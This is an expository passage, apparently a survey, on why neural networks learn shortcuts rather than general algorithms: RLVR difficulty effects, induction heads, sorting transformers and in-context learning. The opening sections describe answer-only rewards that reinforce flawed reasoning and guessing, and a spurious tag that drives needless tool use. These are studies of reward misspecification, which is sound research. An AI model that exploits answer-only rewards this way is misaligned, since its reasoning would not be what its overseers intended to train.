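A checker that correctly identifies right answers can still reward bad reasoning, and GRPO gives such rewards more weight on hard problems. If only one of eight solutions is right, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 for each right solution when seven are right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that answer-only rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, because guessing, unlike giving up, is sometimes rewarded.

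When a model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports little or no improvement from GRPO on problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. Training is most likely to reinforce a shortcut on problems that the model occasionally gets right for the wrong reasons.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes this risk in mathematics. It sorted problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. Problems of medium difficulty improved the model most, and easy and medium problems together worked better than the full training set. The researchers also trained the model on one problem at a time. Some hard problems improved its performance on other problems, but many sharply reduced it, sometimes below its starting level. In the harmful cases, the rewarded solutions often lacked valid reasoning. For one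 geometry problem, the model wrote only the correct answer, 40.

A model can also take shortcuts on the same problems it fails to learn. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.2% of these problems stayed below 10% after training, even though the model had sometimes written the right answer and earned the reward. Repeating the rewarded solutions more often did not help.

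Many of those solutions were poor. In one, the model had to find the volume of a solid region. It described the region as a square, made further errors, and still arrived at the correct answer, 32. Chen and colleagues interpret such solutions as shortcuts that don't generalize, which would explain why rewarding them taught the model so little. After longer training, the reward on some of these problems rose sharply while performance on separate test problems fell, as we would expect if the model had learned answers or tricks specific to those problems.

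These results also show that easy examples are not always enough. The researchers broke the problems the model kept failing into easier subproblems and added these subproblems to the training set. The model learned them well but still made little progress on the original problems. Easy examples were enough in the two-chain task because every long walk repeats the same step, but a mathematics problem may also require the model to work out how to combine the steps.

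### Shortcuts that come with skill

A network can learn a shortcut for reasons other than difficulty. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run Python code. Half of its 1,000 training problems were factual questions, for which searching helps, and half mathematics problems, for which code helps. The researchers added an irrelevant tag, such as a made-up web index number, to every factual question and rewarded only the final answer.

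They then put the tag on school mathematics problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Its accuracy was almost the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the habit.

Placing code-related tags on the mathematics problems in training had much less effect. The model's accuracy had improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had hardly changed on mathematics, so the researchers propose that a model links a tag to a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well. The tag's meaning also mattered. Code-related tags on factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 percentage points.

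Penalizing each tool use that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the habit. The reward for final answers could not do this by itself, because every factual question in training had the tag and no mathematics problem did. Choosing a tool by the tag therefore gave the same result as choosing it by the question on every training example.

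## Variety in the data: when a shortcut fits every training example

When a shortcut is wrong on some training examples, adding more of those examples increases its training loss. This does not work when the shortcut makes no training errors, as with the irrelevant tag in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The choice of training examples can still affect what the network learns, because varied examples may strengthen one rule faster than another.

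### Copying by content or by position

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed a copying task with two perfect solutions. Each training sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and the network must predict that the token after the first trigger will also follow the second. The rest of the sequence is random filler. For example, if # is the trigger, the answer to

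k d m # x p b r #

is x. There are three filler tokens before the first trigger and three between x and the second trigger. These two gaps always have the same length ℓ within a training sequence, but ℓ can differ between sequences.

One solution is an *induction head*, an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues described such heads in language models. The other solution is a positional rule that copies the token at position (p + 1)/2 when the second trigger is at position p. In the example, p is 9 and x is at position 5.

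Because the gaps are equal, both rules are right on every training sequence. They disagree on a sequence with unequal gaps, such as

k # x d m p b r #

where the induction head still copies x but the positional rule copies m. Including such sequences in training would penalize the positional rule directly. Kawata and colleagues left them out and varied only ℓ.

### Why varied gaps weaken the positional rule

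They measure variety by the *max-sum ratio*. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ, the ratio is

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths).

If all the gaps have the same length, R is 1. If they range from 1 to 10 and each length is equally common, R is 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 0.34. If they range from 10 to 19 instead, R is about 0.14. Both sets have ten lengths, but the shortest length accounts for much more of the sum in the first set.

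Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how R compares with a threshold of order 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens. When R is well below the threshold, the trained network copies correctly for all gap lengths that fit in its input, whether or not the gaps are equal. When R is well above it, the network fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. The theorem does not give the exact threshold.

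The proof is for a one-layer transformer whose input at each position includes the position itself, the token there and the token before it. (In an ordinary transformer, an earlier layer would have to bring in the previous token.) Training consists of one large step for the weights that turn what the network reads into an answer, then one for the attention weights.

At the start, attention is even across the whole sequence, so the longer the sequence, the less attention the right token gets and the weaker the signal from that sequence. This is why the ratio divides by ℓ. The second training step then strengthens two kinds of link:

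- A positional link connects the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer. Sequences with ℓ = 3 link position 9 to position 5, and sequences with ℓ = 4 link position 11 to position 6. Each length strengthens a different link, so the strongest one is proportional to the largest q(ℓ)/ℓ.
- A content link connects a trigger to any token that comes right after the same trigger. This link is the same for every gap length, so the contributions add up to the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ.

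R compares these two strengths. Each sequence contains only one of the N triggers, so each trigger's content link gets about 1/N of the total. All triggers share the same positional links, so the strength of those links isn't divided. With five triggers, each content link has a relative strength of 0.2, while the strongest positional link has a strength of 0.34 for gaps of 1 to 10 and 0.14 for gaps of 10 to 19. Ignoring constant factors, only the longer gaps favour the induction head.

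### The cost of longer sequences

Longer gaps also make training take more compute, since the compute for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. The table compares some training sets, using the average of ℓ² as a measure of compute per sequence.

| Gap lengths in training | Max-sum ratio | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 to 10, equally common | 0.34 | 38.5 |
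| 1 to 100, equally common | 0.19 | 3,383.5 |
| 10 to 19, equally common | 0.14 | 218.5 |
| 1 to 10, in proportion to length | 0.10 | 55 |

Widening the range of gap lengths is an inefficient way to lower the ratio. If all lengths are equally common and the shortest gap is 1, the longest has to be 12,367 to bring the ratio down to 0.1, compared with only 26 if the shortest gap is 10.

The mix in the last row needs the least computation per sequence for a ratio of 0.1. Kawata and colleagues proved that if R must be at most 1/N, this minimum comes from using lengths 1 to N, each in proportion to its length. Every length then contributes equally to the sum, so no positional link is stronger than the others. The best mix might be different if the calculation also included how many sequences the network needs.

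### Tests of the theory

Kawata and colleagues trained one-layer networks on 8,192 sequences each, using a different range of gap lengths, between 3 and 15, for different networks. They tested the networks on sequences of the same total lengths, but with the first trigger moved so that the gaps were unequal. For a given shortest gap, accuracy tended to rise with the longest gap, and networks with more triggers needed a wider range.

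The errors also matched the theory. Some networks copied the token at position (p + 1)/2, as the positional rule predicts. Others copied the token at the position that was correct for the shortest training gap, wherever the second trigger was. This error is also expected, because short gaps produce the strongest positional links. Both errors became rarer as the range widened.

The same trend appeared in three-layer transformers with ordinary training, which did not receive the previous token as part of the input, but the change was more gradual than in the one-layer networks. These transformers had only one trigger, and R can never exceed 1, yet they still made positional errors when the range was narrow, so treating 1/N as an exact cut-off would be misleading. The theory is better for predicting which of two training sets will favour the induction head than for determining whether a particular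 set is varied enough.

Kawata and colleagues relate their result to research on in-context learning, in which the variety of training tasks affects what a model can learn from examples in its prompt.

### When variety removes a useful pattern

In copying, every sequence strengthens the same content rule, whatever its gap length. Variety can have the opposite effect when the algorithm itself depends on a regular pattern in the data. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on problems such as

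a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

Training problems had one to five steps, and the network had to answer without writing any of them out. Results wrapped around at 23, so they were always between 0 and 22.

When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the network solved all new problems of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Activation patching indicated that it worked out each result at the end of an equation and passed it to the next. When the researchers restricted each token's attention to the current equation, the network could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could also attend to the previous equation.

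They then trained the network on the same kind of problem with the equations shuffled. The table shows its accuracy on new problems. The last row shows the share of problems in which no variable is subtracted, calculated from how the researchers generated the problems.

| Order of equations in the test | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 100% | 87% | 57% | 43% | 23% |
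| Reverse | 100% | 81% | 51% | 38% | 19% |
| Random | 100% | 83% | 53% | 37% | 23% |
| Share with no subtracted variable | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% | 24% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network added and subtracted the numbers directly, without working out the variables. In the example above, c = 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, and the order of the equations doesn't matter. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 must change sign, and another subtracted variable later in the chain would change them back. The sign of each number then depends on which equations come after it in the calculation, so the network has to trace the variables.

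On five-step problems in forward order, the network was right 92% of the time when no variable was subtracted, 20% when one was, and 3% to 5% when two or more were. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. By six steps, the network's overall accuracy was close to the share of problems that chaining alone can solve. On shorter problems it did better than chaining alone would, so it must have learned to handle some subtracted variables.

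Unlike the positional rule in copying, chaining gave the wrong answer on many of the training problems, including about two-thirds of those with five steps. The network may have memorized the answers to some of these. When the researchers included every possible order of the equations in training, the loss on new problems hardly fell and the network quickly overfitted.

Fixed order helps because the variable in each equation is always the result of the previous equation, so the network can look one equation back without checking the variable's name. This method is an algorithm for ordered problems, but it would presumably fail on shuffled ones, so it is a shortcut if shuffled problems count as valid inputs.

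Shuffled problems may not exceed the network's capacity, even though it has to find the order of the equations as well as do the arithmetic. Lin and colleagues did not establish a capacity limit, and some of their results count against one. Doubling the number of layers to 24 did not improve accuracy, but more data did. They tested a 24-layer network, initialized with GPT-2's pretrained weights, on forward-order five-step problems in which all four possible variables were subtracted. It solved 5% of them after training on 25,000 problem templates of each length from two to five steps, 25% with 50,000, and 47% when the number of five-step templates rose to 500,000.

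Lin and colleagues conclude that more data does not correct the underlying flaw. But only one in 256 five-step training problems was of this hardest kind, so its rarity could explain much of the remaining failure.

They also tested four large language models from 2024 on three-step problems, telling them to answer directly. On problems written in words with the steps in order, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94% with no subtracted variables, 47% with one and 28% with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98%, 79% and 35%. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

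Chaining would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not look inside these models, and tracking sign changes may be harder for other reasons. Claude's score on problems with two subtracted variables fell from 35% to 5% when the steps were in reverse order. Chaining doesn't depend on order, so the model was probably doing something else as well.

### Cues that are hard to balance away

If a shortcut relies on a known cue, a developer can try to choose training examples so that the cue doesn't predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the logic puzzles on which BERT had failed to learn to reason. Puzzles with more rules were more likely to have the answer "yes", so the researchers discarded puzzles until "yes" and "no" were equally common for each number of rules.

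The balanced puzzles showed that BERT had used this cue. A model trained on the original rules-first puzzles scored 95.5% on six-step puzzles of the same kind, but 88.3% on balanced ones. Training on balanced puzzles raised accuracy on six-step answers-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, but the model still had not learned the algorithm.

Balancing even one cue required generating many extra puzzles. Suppose a share p of the puzzles in a group have the answer "yes", where p is more than half. Balancing the group means keeping all the "no" puzzles and an equal number of "yes" puzzles, which is a share 2(1 − p) of the group. To end up with as many puzzles as before, the researchers need to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. They also wanted to keep the original mix of puzzle sizes, so the most lopsided group determined the size of the whole sample. They generated ten times as many puzzles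 as they needed and balanced only those with up to 80 rules. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times as many.

Other cues include the number of facts and the average length of the rules, because a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply. Combining cues makes the answer more predictable, and therefore harder to balance:

| Puzzles that have | Answer is "yes" | Puzzles to generate |
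|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are minimums, since each is for a single combination of values and others may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues argue that almost any natural way of generating logic puzzles will make the number of rules correlate with the answer, since adding rules can make a statement provable but never unprovable. Other cues may exist that nobody has thought of.

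### Changing what the network has to predict

Another option is to leave the cues in place and require the network to output something the cues do not predict. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the BERT experiment and compared BERT with two versions of BART, a model of similar size that can write text. One version wrote a whole proof followed by the answer. The other chose one rule at a time, and an ordinary program applied the rule and updated the list of facts. The table gives accuracy over puzzles of zero to six steps.

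| Training and test puzzles | Answer only | Whole proof | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first, then answers first | 84.7% | 75.2% | 99.99% |
| Answers first, then rules first | 75.0% | 80.6% | 99.87% |

Writing whole proofs did not remove the shortcut. The whole-proof model's score on answers-first puzzles rose from 75.2% to 83.2% when it was trained on puzzles with a balanced number of rules, which suggests that it had been using the number of rules as a cue. The model that chose single steps only had to find a rule whose conditions already held, and the number of rules in the puzzle is little help in finding one.

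György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, had more success with written reasoning. They trained a transformer on rules-first puzzles with the steps written out, and it scored 100% on new rules-first puzzles and 99.9% on answers-first ones. It may have done better because the written solutions repeated the full list of known facts after every step, so the network could choose the next step from the latest list, much like the model that had a program to update the facts.

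### Examples that random sampling misses

A wrong rule can fit every example in a random training set, even when no simple cue predicts the answer. György and colleagues give the example of comparing two m-digit binary numbers. Every possible pair can appear in training, and the rules "the left number is larger" and "the left number is at least as large" both answer "yes" about half the time. But the rules give different answers only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 1/2ᵐ.

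For 20-digit binary numbers, about one random pair in a million is equal. A training set of 500,000 pairs is therefore more likely than not to contain no equal pair. Without one, no learning method can tell from the data which of two rules is right if they differ only on equal pairs. György and colleagues prove that if two rules disagree on a random example with probability P, any method given fewer than 1/(2P) examples will fail at least a quarter of the time to identify the right rule when it is a particular one of the two.

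A person who knew the rule would include some equal pairs. Both rules here are linear classifiers, which give each digit a weight and answer "yes" if the weighted total passes a cut-off. György and colleagues prove that for any such rule on d digits, one standard learning method can find the rule exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. Two 20-digit numbers have 40 digits in total, so the limit is 82 examples. The set depends on the method, though, and they expect a neural network to do very poorly with so few.

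### Stored answers and combined facts

A lookup table also fits every training example, and whether a network keeps one can depend on the proportions of different kinds of data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on invented facts. An *atomic fact* is a single statement, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". An *inferred fact* combines two of them, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The networks trained on the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, and had to complete other inferred facts without writing out the intermediate name.

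A network can store each inferred fact separately, or it can look up the two atomic facts behind it in turn. Both methods can fit the training data perfectly. If A is the number of atomic facts that appear in combinations, and φ is the number of inferred facts in training divided by A, then storing everything separately takes (1 + φ)A entries. Looking up two facts in turn takes at most 2A, because the network needs one copy of the facts in its lower layers for the first lookup and another in its upper layers for the second. At φ = 7.2, separate storage takes 8.2A entries, compared with at most 2A for the two lookups. Wang, Yue and colleagues argue that training gradually moves towards the more compact method, partly because of a penalty on large weights, and that a higher φ makes this happen sooner.

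Their experiments support the link between the ratio φ and the speed of learning. At φ = 7.2, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps but got at most 9.2% of new inferred facts right. It needed about 50 times as much training to get nearly all of them right. At φ = 18, it got 96.7% right before it had finished fitting the training data. When the researchers kept the ratio at 9 and changed the number of people and things in the data, the pattern stayed the same, so the proportion of inferred facts mattered rather than the total amount of data.

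In these networks each entity had 20 relations, so φ could not go much above 19. At a ratio of 18, then, the network was trained on nearly every possible combination, which is unlikely for facts about the real world. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), for example, starts from 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts about places, a ratio of only 0.5, and uses a language model to generate enough facts to raise the ratio to 8.

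Longer chains of facts are harder still. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained similar networks to combine two, three or four facts without writing out the steps. The data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts. Starting with easier examples reduced the amount but did not eliminate the problem.

### Facts that never appear in combination

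A high ratio did not help with every kind of new combination. Wang, Yue and colleagues showed the network 5% of the atomic facts only on their own, never as part of an inferred fact. The network learned these facts, but its accuracy at combining them with each other was still zero after two million training steps. The researchers attribute this to the upper layers storing only facts that the network used in the second lookup during training.

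A different task gave the opposite result. When the networks had to compare two entities, for example by age, they succeeded even with facts they had seen only in isolation. They looked up both ages at the same time, in the same layers, so one copy of each fact was enough.

Later experiments confirmed that the second lookup is the obstacle. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that with enough training, a network could use an uncombined fact in the first lookup but not in the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. When Ye, Yao and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position in all training combinations, the network failed on new combinations that needed those facts there, though it could still use them in the first position. Facts that appeared more often in the second position became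 usable there sooner.

This suggests that showing the facts in the right position might be enough, without showing the combinations. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) tested this on a smaller set of facts. They presented every atomic fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder token, which moved the fact to the position of the second lookup. Accuracy on combinations of previously uncombined facts rose from near zero to perfect, although they hadn't changed the network or added any new combinations to the training data.

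Position alone was not enough. When Venuto and Venuto used the placeholder only for the uncombined facts, the network failed to combine them. It succeeded only if the facts that did appear in combinations also had a placeholder version. Venuto and Venuto suggest that these facts connect the new format to the method the network has already learned for combining facts. Without any combinations in training, the network did not learn to combine facts at all.

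A network can also avoid storing each fact twice by running the same layers more than once, so that both lookups can use the same stored facts. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) proposes that such a network can still lose this ability through a shortcut. If the network works out the answer on the first pass, it can copy that answer on the next one, and the training example then no longer trains the lookup that both steps are supposed to share.

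## What decides when the data do not: initialization, order and training time

The claim that the training distribution decides what a network learns depends on two premises:

1. The training distribution fixes the average loss of every possible setting of the network's weights.
2. The average loss fixes which of these settings training reaches.

Premise 1 is true by definition, once someone has chosen the network and the penalty for wrong answers. Premise 2 is false. If several settings have the same loss, the loss does not determine which one training reaches. Training can also end at a setting that does not have the lowest loss. In either case, the outcome depends on something besides the data, such as the random starting weights, the order of the examples or the length of training.

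McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models were an early sign of this. The models were trained on the same sentences but scored very differently when subjects and objects were swapped. Small transformers that learn to sort numbers are a clearer case, because researchers have identified the competing solutions.

### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to write out lists of 16 different whole numbers from smallest to largest. The numbers were drawn at random from a range such as 1 to 128. Each layer had one attention head, and the tokens carried no position labels, which would have made longer lists harder to handle. Every network received the same examples in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

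Gatmiry and colleagues took trained networks that sorted 16-number lists perfectly and switched off the attention in the second layer. Some networks still sorted every list, others got almost none right, and hardly any fell in between. The researchers call a solution *single-stage* if it works without the second layer's attention and *two-stage* if it doesn't.

On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, even when the list contained every number in the range, but the single-stage networks did not. The single-stage networks also failed on some lists of the training length, such as 16 consecutive numbers in shuffled order, so they had learned a shortcut even for N = 16. An ordinary test would not reveal this failure, because with numbers from 1 to 128, only about one random list in 10¹⁸ consists of 16 consecutive numbers. Training used about 250 million lists.

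### Why longer lists are harder

To write the next number, a network has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. The difference between the two is called the gap. In single-stage networks, attention falls mostly on the right number but also on slightly larger ones, and later parts of the network seem to pick the answer from this mixture. About 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention at the training length, compared with 8.7 at eight times that length. In the first layer of two-stage networks, the figures were about 1.5 and 3.1.

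In a list of K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and a fraction K/N of the gaps are 1. The table gives both values for N = 128 and the expected number of places in a list where four consecutive numbers occur.

| Numbers in the list | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 7.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Gaps equal to 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Runs of four consecutive numbers | 0.02 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 125 |

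Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the failures to small gaps, which are rare at the training length and common in longer lists. But a 16-number list has almost two gaps of 1 on average, and the single-stage networks handled those without errors. Training lists rarely contain crowded stretches, and four consecutive numbers occur in only about one list in fifty.

In two-stage networks, the first layer handles many of the small gaps and the second handles the larger ones. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for its search, and a short interval is easier to search than the whole list. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number while the network was finding the successor of 250, the second layer's attention usually fell between 250 and that number. But the second layer's attention did not move much past 300, however large the chosen number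 was.

The training distribution still affects what a single-stage network can do. Even single-stage networks could sort consecutive numbers when trained on lists of 64 numbers between 1 and 256. But training on longer lists made both kinds of network worse at handling very large gaps between numbers, which are rare in such lists.

### Steering by the starting weights

The starting weights are random numbers, and their scale is their standard deviation. Gatmiry and colleagues changed the scale of one layer at a time and trained 100 networks in each condition:

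| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

The layer with larger starting weights may receive larger updates and develop first. If that layer solves the task by itself, the errors disappear before the other has learned anything useful, and learning stops.

A toy calculation shows how a small difference can have such a large effect. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a network outputs a³ + b³, where a and b are the strengths of two parts that could each produce the correct output alone. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to a² times the remaining error, and b at a rate proportional to b² times the same error. If a starts at 0.013 and b at 0.010, a supplies more than 99.99% of the final output. Even if a starts at only 0.0101, it supplies 88%. The sorting networks are more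 complicated, but they also have parts that learn faster as they grow and compete to remove the same error.

The task and the size of the network also affect which solution the network is likely to learn. Nearly all the networks were single-stage when the numbers ranged from 1 to 64, and most were two-stage when the range was 1 to 512. With a range of 1 to 256, widening the network reduced the share of two-stage solutions from 100% to zero. The researchers think networks learn to use the second layer when the task is hard for the first layer alone. Chance therefore matters most at intermediate difficulty, where neither solution has a clear advantage.

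### Are simpler solutions better?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find some simple functions before complex ones. People often use it to explain why neural networks generalize well, assuming that simpler solutions are more likely to be right on new inputs. Sorting is a counterexample if using fewer layers counts as simpler, because most networks with equal starting scales found the single-stage solution, which generalized worse.

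Finding the smallest number in a list gave the opposite result. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time with repeats allowed. Some networks used one layer's attention and others used both layers', and those that used one did better on longer lists. Those that used both failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer.

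The single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. One possible reason is that the minimum has to get more attention than all the copies of a competing number combined. If the minimum has a score of a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has a score of a₂, then a₁ − a₂ has to be greater than log n, which is 2.3 for ten copies and 4.6 for a hundred. Repeats also become more common in longer lists, but they evidently did less damage than numbers crowded near the minimum.

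So we can't predict which solution will generalize just by counting layers. We also have to know which inputs each solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common. The number of layers is also only one measure of simplicity. A procedure that sorts every list has a shorter description than one that sorts every list except the crowded ones, even if a network needs more layers to carry it out.

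Networks that use only one layer can still sort well. In one experiment with two attention heads per layer, every network was single-stage, and all of them sorted long lists correctly.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

Like the starting weights, the order of the training examples can affect which method a model learns. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Some models learned a pairwise method much like the one Liu and colleagues constructed. Others first determined whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then identified the correct one among those left. Both methods appeared even when the order of the training data was the only difference between runs.

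Both methods were accurate at the training length, but models that used only the pairwise method generally did better on longer sequences. The evidence for the two methods comes from several tests of the models' internal activity, although Li and colleagues note that other mechanisms could produce the same results.

An extra training stage could determine the method. Models that first learned to predict only odd or even then used the odd–even method, including pretrained models that would otherwise have used the pairwise one. The easier task taught a correct intermediate result but led to a method that usually generalized less well, so it is an exception to the benefits of easy examples. Models trained from scratch always learned the pairwise method if they first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents with recurring topics. Training first on random documents made no difference.

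### Memorizing or generalizing from a prompt

In these examples, the competing solutions had nearly the same training loss. Training can also settle on a solution with a clearly higher loss than another, as shown by research on in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers prompts of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y = w·x + noise. Each x is a list of eight numbers, and so is w, which stays the same throughout a prompt. The network has to predict y for each new x. The researchers drew M different values of w before training and used only those. Two strategies are possible:

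- The *memorizing* strategy stores all M values. It gives each one a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. It then uses the weighted average as its estimate of w.
- The *generalizing* strategy, ridge regression, estimates w from the examples alone. If w is a single number, the estimate is the sum of the products xy divided by (the sum of x² plus σ²).

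Suppose w is a single number, the stored values are 1 and 4, and σ² is 0.25. If the true value is 1 and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 1, the memorizing strategy estimates 1.00 and the generalizing strategy estimates 0.80. Now suppose the true value is 2, which never occurred in training, and the prompt contains four examples with x = 1 and y = 2. The memorizing strategy still estimates 1.00, while the generalizing strategy estimates 1.88. Memorizing is the best strategy for the training distribution, but it is a shortcut if other values of w count as valid inputs.

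With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing strategy, and with more tasks they moved towards the generalizing one. Training on more sequences per task, without adding tasks, brought them closer to the memorizing strategy when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it brought them closer to the generalizing strategy, although memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

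The number of tasks measures variety, as the max-sum ratio does for copying, but the threshold did not depend on it alone. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

### When a generalizing strategy fades

A network may also generalize for a while and then switch to memorizing. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found this in regression, classification, and predicting draws from an urn. With a moderate number of training tasks, the networks first resembled the generalizing strategy and later the memorizing one. Stopping training early would therefore produce a different solution from continuing with the same data.

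They explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Let N be the number of training steps and D the number of training tasks. The preference for memorizing is

η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − C(D),

where ΔL is how much lower the training loss of the memorizing strategy is, C is a penalty for its extra complexity, and α and γ are constants. The network's prediction is a mixture in which memorizing has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

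Early in training, N is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network generalizes unless there are very few tasks to store. As N grows, the better fit of the memorizing strategy counts for more. The two strategies have equal weight when

N = (C/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks increases C, because the network has more to store, and reduces ΔL, because a large collection of stored tasks nearly covers all possible ones. If α were 0.5, doubling C and halving ΔL would delay the switch by a factor of 16. If ΔL became small enough, the switch would never happen in practice.

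Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity from the size of each strategy's compressed code and data. They then fitted three constants, including one that controls how strongly complexity counts, to the behaviour of trained networks. The resulting formula closely predicted the networks' outputs (average R² of 0.97 in regression), including under conditions they had not used for fitting. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorized more. But the formula covers only two strategies, and the researchers tested it on sequences from the training tasks, where the difference between the strategies matters less than on new tasks.

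It also conflicts with the threshold that Raventós and colleagues proposed, above which further training only brings a network closer to the generalizing strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. The experiments with more tasks than the threshold may have ended before the drift became visible, but Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of it when they trained small transformers for four times as long.

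### A race and a limit

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest how to reconcile these results. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. A network could memorize the tables and identify which chain had produced a sequence, or use an induction head to estimate the probabilities from the sequence.

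The outcome depended on the number of chains in training:

| Number of chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorizes without forming an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms an induction head, then switches to memorizing |
| Above about 7,000 | It keeps using the induction head |

The lower boundary depends on whether the network memorizes the chains before it forms an induction head. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a mixture of the predictions from these two parts, memorization and the induction head. Training shifts the mixture towards the part that is currently better, and each part's updates are proportional to its share, so a share of 0.9 scales updates by nine times as much as a share of 0.1. An early lead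 can therefore settle the outcome even if the other part would have done better in the end.

One test of this slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, and the boundary moved up by about a factor of two. Another sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, and the boundary moved up by a factor of ten.

Near the boundary, the random seed decided whether a network formed an induction head early. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains with different seeds, some formed one early and others still had not after 50,000 steps. With many more or many fewer chains, the training distribution favors one solution strongly enough that the seed is unlikely to change the outcome.

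The upper boundary seems to reflect how many tables the network can store and retrieve. Its value is less certain, because near it the switch to memorizing takes too long to observe. Gibson and colleagues found that the time before the switch grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, and inferred a limit of about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating the share of chains that the networks had memorized gave a limit of about 5,000. If a similar limit applies to regression, the networks of Raventós and colleagues may have been above it, in which case longer training would not have made them memorize.

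### The order of the examples

Starting weights and data order can also act together. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distances between them. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training problem, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On problems that mixed the two groups, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 reached 30%.

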